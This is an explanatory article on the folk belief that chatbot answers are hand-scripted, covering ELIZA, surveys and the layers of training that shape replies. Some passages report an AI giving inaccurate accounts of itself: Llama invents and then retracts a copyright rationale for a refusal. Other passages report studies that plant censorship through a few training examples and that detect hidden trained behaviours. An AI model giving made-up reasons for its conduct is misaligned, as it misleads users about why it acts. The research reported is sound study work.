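# The belief that chatbot answers are scripted or hand-programmed by developers

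## The belief and the three claims inside it

The scripting belief is the idea that a chatbot's developers wrote its answers into it, as text or as code. People who hold it think that someone at the company put in a chatbot's refusal to do what the user asked, its political lean or its mistake. For most of the history of chatbots they would have been roughly right, because chatbots from the 1960s through the early 2010s mostly used lines that somebody had typed in. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok instead run on language models, which are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, using patterns learned in training. The belief is partly true of these systems, and how true depends on the answer and on what the believer means.

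Suppose a user asks the app from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. An answer begins to appear, then a refusal replaces it. "They programmed it to say that," the user complains. This complaint contains three claims. The cause claim is that a person wrote a rule or text that produced this answer. The intent claim is that the developers wanted this answer. The control claim is that the developers could change this answer exactly, at will and without side effects.

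*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) uses DeepSeek's R1 model as a case study. The intent claim holds in this case, because DeepSeek trained R1 under state-mandated constraints. The cause claim is about half right. People wrote the filters on DeepSeek's servers, which are separate from the model and interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics. But part of the censorship is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and nobody wrote a sentence about Tiananmen there for the model to recite. The evidence for the control claim is mixed. DeepSeek published the weights, and outside groups retrained or edited them to produce versions that refuse less and still reason well. That took considerable work, and by Lin's account the edited versions "largely" kept their benchmark scores, so this falls short of changing one answer and nothing else.

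Each claim can also hold without the other two. Rose, a chatbot by Bruce Wilcox, won the 2014 Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for the most human-like program. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (Pereira, Coheur and colleagues, 2016) reprints a transcript in which a judge asks Rose what the weather is like where she is, and Rose replies, "I'm an American woman." Presumably an author wrote that line for a question about who Rose was, and a loose pattern triggered it at the wrong moment, so a person caused the answer even though nobody wanted it there.

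The party line in R1's weights is the opposite case, because the developers wanted the slant and trained it into the model without writing the answers. Control on its own is rarer, but the older chatbot Jabberwacky may be an example. It stored what users typed and later tried those remarks on other users, so an insult from Jabberwacky could have come from an earlier user. Its maker, Rollo Carpenter, would have neither written nor wanted the insult, but if it was stored as a separate entry, he could have deleted it without changing anything else. This is a guess, because Carpenter never published the design.

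### Folk theories

The scripting belief is what researchers call a folk theory, an informal explanation that ordinary users form of how a system works. In an early study of folk theories, *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about how they heated their houses and found two explanations of the thermostat dial. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, so a higher setting makes the furnace give out more heat per minute. Engineers reject the valve theory, but Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 percent of Americans held it.

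The study is useful here because it links belief to behavior. A man Kempton calls Bill said that when he was cold he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of hot air out fast, then turn it down again. That makes sense only if the valve theory is true. Automatic recordings from New Jersey include one house where somebody moved the dial at least hourly whenever people were awake, as a valve theorist would. But Kempton had no interviews from that house and admitted that a family quarrel about the temperature could produce the same pattern.

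Social media researchers took up the idea about thirty years later. Facebook uses an algorithm to choose which posts each user sees. In *I Always Assumed That I Wasn't Really That Close to Her*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) studied 40 Facebook users and found that 62.5 percent did not know that any selection took place. In a follow-up paper, *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) examined what people think once they do know. They showed 40 users alternative displays of their feeds, interviewed them before, during and after, and collected ten folk theories. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"* lists the theories with quotes from the participants. Some are modest, such as the theory that the feed shows more of the friends a user interacts with. In the "Eye of Providence" theory, Facebook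 is all-seeing and unknowable.

Eslami and colleagues defined folk theories as "non-authoritative conceptions of the world" that arise among non-professionals and spread informally. DeVito, Hancock and colleagues compared four definitions in *The Algorithm and the User* (2018) and found that all four describe folk theories as informal but differ on how far a folk theory has to be about causes. That difference hardly matters for the scripting belief, which is plainly a theory about causes. Lin offers a more relevant caution, that "folk" describes the kind of explanation and not the person giving it. By that definition, researchers and policymakers have folk theories of language models too.

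Wrong theories are worth studying mostly because people act on them. The users in the Facebook interviews made plans that depended on their theories, and one of them would "like" a post and then hide it, to register approval without getting more of the same. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 young users of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. They argue that usefulness matters more than correctness, since a theory that helps a person reach a goal is good enough for that person. They also found that people assemble their theories from several sources, and they cite cognitive science to show that such theories are often fragmentary and need not be consistent. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) suggests that people end up with a variety of flawed theories, each useful in some situations,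 because most social media algorithms force users into trade-offs. The same person could therefore plausibly say that a chatbot "learned from the internet" and also that the company "told it to say that".

People draw on similar sources to explain chatbots. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) reports focus groups in which laypeople based their theories on terms like "machine learning", their own sessions with a chatbot, and analogies to familiar objects. The most familiar object here may well be an ordinary computer program, which follows the instructions its author wrote.

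### When chatbots really were scripted

ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, was such a program. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described it in 1966, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains the method with a rule in two halves. The template is (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. The reply pattern is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where the 3 stands for whatever landed in the third slot of the template. The rule works like this:

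1. The user types "It seems that you hate me". The program scans the sentence from left to right, looking up each word in a list of keywords, and finds "you".
2. It tries the templates filed under that keyword. (0 YOU 0 ME) fits, and cuts the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. It throws away the first part, drops the third into the reply pattern, and prints WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU.

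When a sentence contained no keyword, the program replied with a content-free remark or with something it had prepared from an earlier line. Weizenbaum stored the script as data, separate from the program, so a new script could give it a new character or even a new language (Welsh and German versions existed). Lane, Hay and colleagues typed in the original code, about 2,600 lines with its supporting functions, from a printout in Weizenbaum's archive, and had it holding conversations again in December 2024 (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025).

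For ELIZA the cause claim is true, because every word of the reply came from either Weizenbaum or the user. The intent claim is weaker. Given the sentence "Before you arrived my sister phoned me", that same rule on its own produces WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I ARRIVED MY SISTER PHONED YOU, which no author would want. The control claim is about as close to true for ELIZA as for any chatbot, since an author with enough patience could always add a rule for one exact sentence and leave everything else alone. Changing an existing rule, though, could have side effects. Tightening the template to (0 YOU 1 ME), which allows exactly one word between "you" and "me", would prevent the nonsense reply, but the rule would also stop working on "It seems you love and hate me", one of Weizenbaum's own examples.

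Later chatbots used the same method with more rules. A.L.I.C.E., which Richard Wallace began in 1995, ran on AIML, a markup language. On Pandorabots, a hosting service that used AIML, the "botmaster" typed in the sentences the bot should recognize and the responses it should give. Pereira and colleagues write that by February 2015 Pandorabots was reporting more than 225,000 botmasters and 250,000 bots, and that in January 2013 Apple was looking for writers for Siri, its voice assistant.

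The people who made these programs thought of themselves as authors. Juergen Pirner, whose Jabberwock won the Loebner Prize in 2003, held that a chatbot's failures are the fault of its author, not its engine. That is fair for a scripted bot, because one can open the file, find the line and see what its writer overlooked. Jabberwacky was among the exceptions, but Pereira and colleagues still concluded that scripting was at the core of the field. Anyone who formed an idea of chatbots in those years rightly believed that their answers were scripted.

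### What a language model does instead

A language model generates its answer one piece of text at a time, without a script. It uses the text so far to compute how likely each possible next piece is. The software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. OpenAI illustrates this with the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned ___". After enough training text, the model gives "right" a high probability, though no one entered that as a fact. Training adjusts the network's numbers over billions of sentences to improve its predictions, and the result is, in Lin's words, "not a table of canned completions".

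People still write some of the material that shapes a chatbot's answers. Companies collect example answers and ratings for post-training, the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They also put written instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, and they add filters. These practices account for most of what is true in the scripting belief.

OpenAI argued against the belief on 16 February 2023, less than three months after it launched ChatGPT, when users were posting answers they considered politically biased. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes the company's models as neural networks whose behaviors are learned from data, "not programmed explicitly". It compares the process to training a dog, though it calls the analogy imperfect. The comparison helps distinguish what a developer intends from what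 causes the behavior. A trainer wants the dog to sit and rewards it for sitting, but doesn't specify which muscles it should move.

OpenAI's equivalent of the trainer was a group of human reviewers, who rated possible answers to a range of example requests under guidelines that the company wrote. Some guidelines were specific, such as not completing requests for illegal content, and others were broad, such as avoiding a position on controversial topics. OpenAI could not foresee every request and write detailed instructions for it, so it relied on the model to generalize from the ratings. It admitted that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have answered, and sometimes failed to refuse when it should have.

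OpenAI's post deserves a good deal of weight on the mechanism, since it matches the technical literature. OpenAI also denied any intent to bias the model, saying that its guidelines instructed reviewers not to favor any political group and that any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". But the company was defending itself there, and a written rule against favoritism doesn't show what the model learned from the reviewers' ratings. Nor does the post rule out human influence, since OpenAI has plenty of it through writing the guidelines.

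### The forms the belief takes

People rarely state the scripting belief in full. It tends to turn up in one of four forms.

- Prewritten answers. Here the reply exists before the question does, and the chatbot fetches it. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports interviews with 19 chatbot users, eight of whom pictured ChatGPT as a kind of searcher that picks out keywords, looks them up and combines what it finds. One of the eight imagined rules that match keywords to databases, and another assumed that humans helped to produce the replies. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites earlier work in which users commonly expected decision trees or database lookups. Fetching is not quite scripting, since the stored text could be anyone's. And some chatbots do search the web, as *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative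 AI* (2026) points out after finding similar assumptions among its participants, but the model still composes the reply word by word.

- Topic rules. The developer has supposedly written "if the user mentions this, refuse". This is ELIZA's keyword list with a censor's purpose, and it is the form with the most truth in it, because some filters work much like that.

- A deliberate political setting. On this view someone at the company chose left or right, as one chooses a language in a menu. Lin describes a close relative, the idea of a neutral model underneath with a removable layer of censorship on top, and rejects it on two grounds: post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and the raw model was never neutral, having absorbed the norms and omissions of its training text. The setting theory bundles all three claims together. If a slant is a switch, then somebody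 set it, meant it, and could flip it back this afternoon at no cost.

- Errors as faulty lines of code. A wrong date or an invented book must come from a mistyped entry or a glitch that a programmer could find and fix. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts tools for studying the insides of models to non-expert audiences, includes a quiz question about a false statement from a chatbot. A wrong entry in a stored database and a temporary glitch are both among the incorrect options. The correct one is that the model predicted likely text, in the same way as it produces true statements. There is no bad line to find. OpenAI's choice of the word "bugs" for its model's biases can't have helped.

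## Who holds the belief, what feeds it and how it responds to correction

The most direct figures on how many people hold the scripting belief come from the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank. Working with the polling firm Tavern Research, it surveyed 2,301 American adults from 1 to 6 August 2025, and two of the questions are relevant to this belief. Searchlight's write-up dealt mostly with attitudes to AI and regulation, but it released the full dataset, which *How do people think AI works?* (2026) uses to examine what respondents thought a chatbot was doing.

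| Question | Answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happens when you ask a tool like ChatGPT a question? | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | It guesses the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | A human in the background writes each answer | 6% |
| How do AI systems learn to write? | They read huge amounts of text | 39% |
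| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |

About one adult in five chose the plainest version of the scripting belief. With a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, the true figure is probably between 18 and 24 percent. The database answer was more than twice as popular. Together the two made up 66 percent, though people who think ChatGPT searches something like an encyclopedia don't necessarily think OpenAI wrote its contents.

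On the question about learning, a third of respondents thought that programmers wrote down rules for how to write, which is a fair description of ELIZA. That is more than the fifth who chose the script, and the analysis doesn't report how far the two groups overlap. The share of adults who hold at least one of the two beliefs would be 33 percent if everyone who chose the script also chose the rules, and 54 percent if nobody did. The same survey could therefore be reported as finding the belief in a fifth of adults or in half.

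Regular chatbot users did no better than the whole sample on the question about how chatbots answer, with almost the same shares choosing next-word prediction (27 percent) and the database (44 percent). The remaining 29 percent chose either the script or the human writer. Since the human-writer answer was about equally common in every group, roughly 23 percent of regular users must have chosen the script. Kempton's thermostat example makes this less surprising, since people can adjust a thermostat for decades without learning what the dial does.

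Frequent users did do better on how AI learns, though, as did college graduates and the youngest adults, while older people tended to choose the answer about programmers' rules. This may be because the news covers training on huge amounts of text, whereas nothing in a chat window shows how the chatbot picks the next word.

Some respondents may also have guessed among the four options. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey respondents who have language models write their answers for them, suggests that some of these people click through multiple-choice questions at random. Random clicks would fall about equally on all four answers, and only 6 percent of Searchlight's respondents chose the human writer, so random clicking can explain at most about 6 points of any answer's share. At least 15 percent would still have picked the script on purpose. This limit doesn't cover people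 who had no idea, ruled out the human writer as silly, and guessed among the other three, and there may be many of them. The four shares add up to 100, so "don't know" either wasn't an option or was left out of the results.

No survey from 2026 seems to have repeated the question, and the nearest ones measure familiarity. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. Forty-four percent had heard a lot about chatbots, up from 28 percent in August 2024, but only 18 percent felt extremely or very confident using one. When YouGov asked in April 2026 what "LLM" stands for, 34 percent of all adults and 41 percent of daily AI users knew it was "large language model". The share who answered correctly ranged from 60 percent of Gen Z to 18 percent of Baby Boomers.

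Neither result shows how people think chatbots produce answers, and someone can know the acronym and still think the answers come from a database. More people have encountered chatbots since August 2025, which may have changed the Searchlight numbers, but the flat result for regular users gives little reason to expect that.

### What people write and draw in their own words

Interviews and open questions avoid ready-made options, but their samples are usually small. The 19 ChatGPT users in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* explained how they thought the chatbot produced a reply, some with drawings. Four treated the process as magic or a black box. Eight, the largest group, pictured a keyword search, which Zhang and colleagues call the "super searcher" view. Six described word-by-word generation, and all six had technical backgrounds.

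The super-searcher group is the relevant one for the scripting belief because its members often expected rules or human intervention to play a part. The Searchlight question makes people choose between a database and a script, but these interviews suggest that many people imagine a combination of the two.

Some of the wrong theories were close to right. One participant supposed that human reviewers might label old replies as good or bad and decide which ones the system could reuse. Zhang and colleagues point out that this closely resembles how OpenAI trained its models on people's ratings. The participant was right about the reviewers but wrong to think that the replies are stored and reused.

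In *Who's Sorry Now*, a study of chatbot apologies, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) analyzed responses from 162 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Participants rated how much control chatbots have over their own decisions and how much responsibility they have for them. The average rating was low, at 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 7. When participants explained their ratings, the most common explanation, at 39 percent, was that a chatbot is just a program. "It only does what it is coded to do," one person wrote. Another 31 percent pointed to the humans who make or use chatbots, and 30 percent wrote that a machine has no consciousness and can't bear responsibility.

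These percentages don't fit a group of 162, but they do fit 195, the number of people recruited before Ashktorab and colleagues excluded 20 pilot responses and 13 participants who failed attention checks or gave poor answers. The tallies therefore probably include those 33 people, which hardly matters for the large categories but could affect the small ones.

In a story about bias used in one study, a fictional user called Alice tells a chatbot that she likes solving problems and working in teams, and it suggests nursing or teaching. She asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. When participants described how they would react to such a mistake, 11.8 percent blamed the way someone had coded the chatbot and 9.2 percent blamed its training data. Out of 195 people, that is 23 and 18, a difference too small to mean much. A larger group, 40 percent, thought the mistake was minor.

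Slightly more participants blamed the code than the training data, even though they had probably read a more or less correct explanation before they gave their reactions. One of the apologies they compared attributed the chatbot's suggestion to "societal biases that are present in my training set".

Participants also read about a wrong reservation time and an invented citation, but the results include no category for blaming the programming for either mistake. For the reservation, 10.8 percent thought the chatbot lacked information. People may think of a programmer when an answer is offensive and of ignorance when it is merely wrong, perhaps because a prejudice seems to need somebody who holds it. But the results list only consolidated categories, so a few people may have blamed the programming for these other mistakes without appearing in the table. Sorting the responses into categories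 also depended on judgment. One participant wrote that the career advice displayed "some pretty blatant sexism in its programming", and Ashktorab and colleagues quote this as an example of someone who found the error serious.

### What "programmed" can mean

That remark about sexism shows why the belief is hard to measure. "Programming" could mean a rule about girls and teaching that somebody typed in, or it could mean however developers made the chatbot, including by training it. Another participant in the same study wrote that chatbots are "limited to how they are programed" and that they "spit out info in a mostly random pattern". Someone who had a script in mind probably wouldn't call the output random, so this participant was presumably using "programed" loosely. Many of the 39 percent who called chatbots just a program may also have been using the word loosely.

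The Searchlight options have the same weakness. A respondent who agrees that programmers "wrote down rules for how to write" might be thinking of a list of canned replies, or of the computer code that runs the training, which programmers did write. People also do supply some answers, which companies collect as examples for post-training, and Scientific American explains that ChatGPT learns which answers are good and bad partly from user feedback. The 23 percent who thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions were wrong mainly about the scale and about how those answers are used.

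Even the answer that counts as correct is incomplete. "LLMs are just autocomplete" is the first of the six misconceptions on Lin's list, because it confuses a model's training task with the whole system a company deploys. A user has some grounds for thinking that ChatGPT looks things up if their last three questions set off a web search, or that it follows a script if they keep running into a filter. Searchlight's question does not allow for the process varying from one answer to the next.

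Even a respondent who does mean a literal script has agreed only to the cause claim, that somebody wrote the text. The survey had no question about whether the developers wanted the answers or could change one of them at will. Someone could believe in a script without believing in intent, for example by thinking that a careless programmer typed in a wrong date. The human-control category in the apology study is a little closer to the control claim, but it combines developers with users, whom some participants expected to check the output or avoid misusing it.

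As a result, we have no good estimate of how many people hold all three claims at once, although that version of the belief is behind most political complaints about chatbots. A better survey would show people one specific answer, such as a refusal, and ask separately who wrote it, whether the company wanted it, and whether the company could change just that answer tomorrow. It would also let people answer "don't know".

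### Where the belief comes from

The belief most likely comes from experience with ordinary software, including the many scripted systems used in customer service. Ashktorab and colleagues use the recorded message about "heavy call volume" as their example of a rote apology, which is fully scripted and triggered by a mechanical condition. People who have spent years using phone menus and help-desk bots have good reason to expect the next chat window to work the same way. The age pattern in the Searchlight data fits this explanation, since older adults, who have had more years of such experience, were more likely to choose the answer about programmers' rules. But older adults differ from Gen Z in many other ways, so the pattern is only weak evidence.

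A language model can also sound scripted when it isn't, because training can make one phrasing so likely that the model keeps generating it afresh. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) reprints an apology that ChatGPT produced in November 2023. ChatGPT apologized if its previous response "was unclear or did not meet your expectations" and added that, as an AI language model, it strove to be accurate and helpful. Magnus and colleagues observe that this could follow any error. Refusals were often just as generic, opening with an apology and then reminding the user that they were talking to an AI. People who get the same sentence twice from a company reasonably conclude that it is a form letter. The same reasoning works for filters that display a fixed message, but not for text that a language model generates.

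Users could test whether an answer is scripted by asking again, since the wording often changes. According to both papers on apologies, the same chatbot may apologize differently on different occasions. But after a refusal, a person probably rewords the request instead of repeating it, and may well assume that the same rule produced the second refusal, even if its wording is new. Nobody seems to have tested whether stock phrases push people toward the scripting belief. An easy experiment would be to show half the participants a refusal in stock wording and the rest the same refusal in fresh wording.

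Journalists and educators add to the confusion when they describe chatbots as "programmed". In February 2023, the World Economic Forum published an explainer by an academic who wanted to correct the idea that ChatGPT is a kind of "super Google". The summary at the top describes chatbots as "programmed to write plausible sentences rather than necessarily true ones". This is a good warning about accuracy, and an expert will automatically read "programmed" as "trained". Other readers may stop believing that chatbots look up answers in a database and start believing that developers script them.

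Chatbots' statements about their own rules also feed the belief. Magnus and colleagues describe an exchange from November 2024 on DuckDuckGo's chat service, which was running Meta's language model Llama. A user asked for links to Llama's sources, and Llama declined. Asked why, it replied that links might violate copyright or look like an endorsement. When the user objected that this made no sense, Llama changed its explanation. It said that its training data contained no web addresses, that it had "been instructed" to leave out direct links, and that it had no "insight into the specific reasons behind this policy". It also apologized for mentioning copyright.

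In this exchange, Llama first gave the user a motive for the rule, then retracted the motive but kept the rule. The claim about training data is hard to believe, since text from the web is full of addresses. The instruction may have been real, because companies that offer somebody else's model often add their own system prompt. Llama may equally have made it up, as it apparently did with the copyright worry. The user can't tell which from the conversation. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots apologize because they echo the kinds of things humans say, and the same account would explain the excuses, since human employees who can't do what a customer wants usually cite a policy.

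Chatbots don't always explain their answers by citing a rule. In October 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini for a story about a surgeon, got one about a "tall, lean man", and asked why it had assumed the surgeon was a man. Gemini replied that this was "a subconscious bias on my part" which reflected historical stereotypes. This explanation didn't mention developers. The question may steer the explanation, so that people who ask "who told you to say that?" hear about instructions and people who ask about assumptions hear about bias. If so, users who already suspect that answers are scripted would tend to get replies that support their suspicion.

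Some of the statements chatbots make about themselves are true, as when Grok repeated real instructions from its system prompt, so it would also be a mistake to ignore them all. It is unknown how much these statements contribute to the belief that answers are scripted. The focus groups by Li and colleagues suggest that people build theories from their own sessions with chatbots, but no one appears to have separated the effect of what a chatbot told people about itself from the effect of everything else they noticed.

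### What correction does

If the belief comes from not knowing how language models work, an explanation ought to weaken it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions.

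The machine video is an excellent short rebuttal of the scripting belief. The narrator explains that earlier chatbots were "hard-coded to output text following strict rules", whereas current models learned from conversations, essays and other writing. The video then demonstrates next-word prediction on the unfinished sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the...". The word "summer" narrows the likely places, and the model may continue with "beach" one time and "mountains" the next.

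People who had watched this video then took a short quiz. One question asked how language models generate text, and one of the wrong options was "By following a complex set of strict rules". The share of people who chose this option minutes after hearing that there aren't any such rules would be especially useful for understanding the scripting belief, but Chen and colleagues don't report it. The figure would have been hard to interpret anyway, since only the machine group took the quiz and nobody took it beforehand. All three videos also mentioned that older chatbots followed rules and newer ones learned from text, so only the group with no video could have served as a comparison.

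The study does report how the explanation affected other beliefs. Viewers of the machine video were more confident than people who saw no video that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70 on a 7-point scale), and felt more positive about language models in general (4.98 against 4.48). The tool video gave tips for writing requests and didn't explain next-word prediction, yet it raised confidence slightly more, to 5.39, so the gain can't have depended on understanding the mechanism.

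Chen and colleagues also asked participants how sure they were of their ratings of what language models can do, from remembering things to feeling tired. People who had seen any of the videos, including the one that taught viewers to think of a chatbot as a caring friend, were surer than people who had seen none. Short explanations seem to make people more certain of whatever they've just heard. This would help a correct explanation take hold, but it would also reinforce the mistake in one that describes chatbots as "programmed to" do things.

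In an August 2025 follow-up on behavior, 604 people answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, whose replies were sometimes wrong and sometimes contradicted themselves. One reply stated that divers can visit a sunken city, then that the government has banned diving there. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 percent of the time, whichever video they had seen. When Theta contradicted itself, agreement fell from 85 to 62 percent overall, and from 87 to 57 percent among those who had watched the machine video. So the explanation made people somewhat more alert to contradictions, at least right after they heard it. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the effect lasted, and the result doesn't show who viewers thought had written the replies.

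Better evidence that people will give up a wrong theory comes from a classroom study, *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), in which students trained small language models. Before and after the training, they explained why such models sometimes produce false or nonsensical text, giving 162 pairs of answers. Mentions of misconceptions, such as that the model "searches the web" or "mistranslates from English to Finnish", fell from 37 to 10. Afterwards, many students attributed the errors to too small a training set or too little training time.

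This is a large drop, though it took hands-on work with a model, and some students may have been repeating vocabulary they had recently learned. The drop was also in a related belief, the database theory that a chatbot "searches the web", and the published examples of misconceptions don't include a script. Too little data explains well why a toy model in a classroom writes gibberish, but it doesn't explain well why a commercial chatbot declines a request or leans to one political side, because the company's guidelines, raters and system prompt may matter a great deal in those cases. A student who has learned only about training data could replace the scripting belief with the equally mistaken idea that developers have nothing to do with the answers.

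People may also distrust a correct explanation because it comes from the chatbot. In the apology study, participants chose between a bare apology, one that explained the error and one that expressed sympathy. Overall they liked the explanation best, and about half of those who chose it cited the explanation as a reason. But when the chatbot had given biased career advice, they preferred the sympathetic apology to the one that cited the training set. Some thought the chatbot was justifying its sexism or passing the blame. Across all the stories, 12 percent of those who rejected an explanatory apology complained that it made excuses or shifted blame.

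The training-set explanation was a reasonable account of the mechanism. But "it was in the data" also sounds like an excuse, more so from a company than from a chatbot. A person who already suspects the company has little reason to take its word on how the product works. OpenAI faced this problem when it answered complaints of political bias in 2023.

Companies could avoid some of that distrust by publishing their instructions instead of describing them, as some developers do with their system prompts. No experiment appears to have tested how this affects the scripting belief. Nor does any seem to have compared a bare refusal with one that names its cause, such as a filter, an instruction or the model's training, and then asked people who wrote the refusal. Publishing a prompt could weaken or strengthen the belief. Readers who find no line about their topic might conclude that nobody wrote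 the answer. But they might also notice that the company does give its chatbot written instructions in plain English, which is much of what they suspected.

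## What produces a refusal, a slant or an error

A company can shape a chatbot's answer at seven layers: pretraining data, post-training, the written specification that guides post-training, the system prompt, search and other tools, filters, and the app's ordinary code. Pretraining and post-training set the model's weights before anyone asks a question, so the company has to train the model again to change their effects. The system prompt, tools, filters and app code act during each conversation, and a company can often change them within a day. Whether somebody "programmed" an answer depends mostly on which layer produced it.

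### Pretraining and next-word probabilities

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. People choose the sources and write the software that gathers and cleans them, but they don't write answers. The result is a set of weights that give every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, depending on the text so far. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

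pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here i stands for one possible next token, pᵢ is its probability and zᵢ is its score. The expression exp(a) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power a. The sum Σⱼ runs over every token j in the model's vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting outside the weights. A lower temperature favors the most likely token more strongly.

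Suppose a user has asked about the Tiananmen protests and only three tokens have a real chance of starting the answer, with these invented scores: 3 for "Sorry", 2 for "The" and 0 for "In". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, "Sorry" rises to about 88 percent. An answer that begins with "Sorry" will probably continue as a refusal. The formula that turns scores into probabilities has no step that checks the topic and triggers a refusal. "Sorry" is the most probable start because training produced weights that give it a high score after this text.

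Developers don't know everything in the training text. According to a company statement in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model only on web pages and e-books, but noticed that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. A model could presumably pick up another chatbot's stock refusals this way, without anyone at either company intending it.

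The training text also has gaps. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, point out that decades of censorship have removed much of what people wrote in Chinese about protests. A model trained on what remains may have little information about a protest because censors who never worked on a chatbot removed it.

Pretraining is the slowest layer to change and the hardest to change precisely. Repeating it for a large model takes weeks or months and a lot of computing power, and dropping a source from the training data affects everything the model would have learned from it.

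### Post-training and the reward formula

OpenAI describes a freshly pretrained model as capable but not very useful, since it may produce inappropriate content and is hard to steer. Post-training usually starts with example answers, which the model learns to predict token by token, just as it learned to predict web pages. Training on ratings comes next. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the training software adjusts the model so that it earns high predicted ratings without moving too far from where it started. The software tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

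J = average of [ r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

In this formula, x is a request from the training set and y is an answer the model generates. The reward r(x, y) is the rating the second network predicts for that answer. The term π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x, calculated by multiplying the softmax probabilities of the answer's tokens. The term π₀(y|x) is the same probability in the starting model. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over many answers, measures how far the model has drifted, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly drift is penalized.

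If training worked perfectly, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). For example, the starting model might refuse a request 10 percent of the time, and refusing might earn one more point of reward than answering. With β at 0.5, the odds of a refusal rise by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, so the trained model refuses 45 percent of the time. With β at 0.25, which means a weaker penalty on drift from the starting model, it refuses 86 percent of the time. Real training only approximates this, but the developers' preference still enters as a numerical reward that changes the odds of each answer.

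Neither the softmax nor the post-training objective contains an instruction to refuse this question. The softmax works with scores, and the objective works with rewards averaged over a large set of requests. The raters may have influenced the answer by preferring a refusal in a thousand similar cases, but none of them wrote a rule about this question.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed that a few training examples can make a model censor a topic. They trained a small Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples mixed with some of the party-line answers that DeepSeek's R1 gives about Taiwan. With 30 of these answers in the training data, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. It did about as well as before on tests of mathematics and science. But the censorship spread to other sensitive topics,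 and the model more often skipped its reasoning on science questions, as R1 does when it gives censored answers.

In another version, the researchers added 10 examples that all ended in the same refusal sentence. The model then censored 98.5 percent of the test questions, compared with 82 percent after 10 ordinary party-line examples. This comes close to a script, because a person can write the sentence and the model can learn to repeat it word for word, but nobody writes a list of the questions that will trigger it.

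Researchers can sometimes trace a finished model's behavior to post-training by comparing the model with its raw version. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in which researchers trained the raw model to match the post-trained model's internal activity on harmless text. The match carried over to everything else they tried except politically sensitive questions about China, and a pair of Llama-2 models had no such gap. This suggests that the behavior came from post-training. The paper does not call it deliberate, because the comparison can't separate something a developer installed from any other effect of post-training.

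A round of post-training is much quicker than pretraining, but it is still a training run, and the company has to test the result for changes it didn't want.

### Specifications and constitutions

Some companies write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has the Model Spec, first published in 2024, and Anthropic has what it calls a constitution for Claude. These documents are the nearest thing to the rulebook that many users imagine. The Model Spec forbids help with certain things, such as making a bomb. It also sets defaults that users can override and gives short examples of good and bad answers. In one example, where a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the good answer provides the plan and the bad one is a long discussion of whether such a company is ethical.

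The rules in OpenAI's Model Spec affect a chatbot's answers indirectly, through training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and names people, rather than the model, as its main audience. Developers can write example answers that follow the rules, or have a grader score answers against them. In the method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about the written rules before it answers. That is closer to consulting a rulebook, although the model works from what it has learned of the rules and may misapply them.

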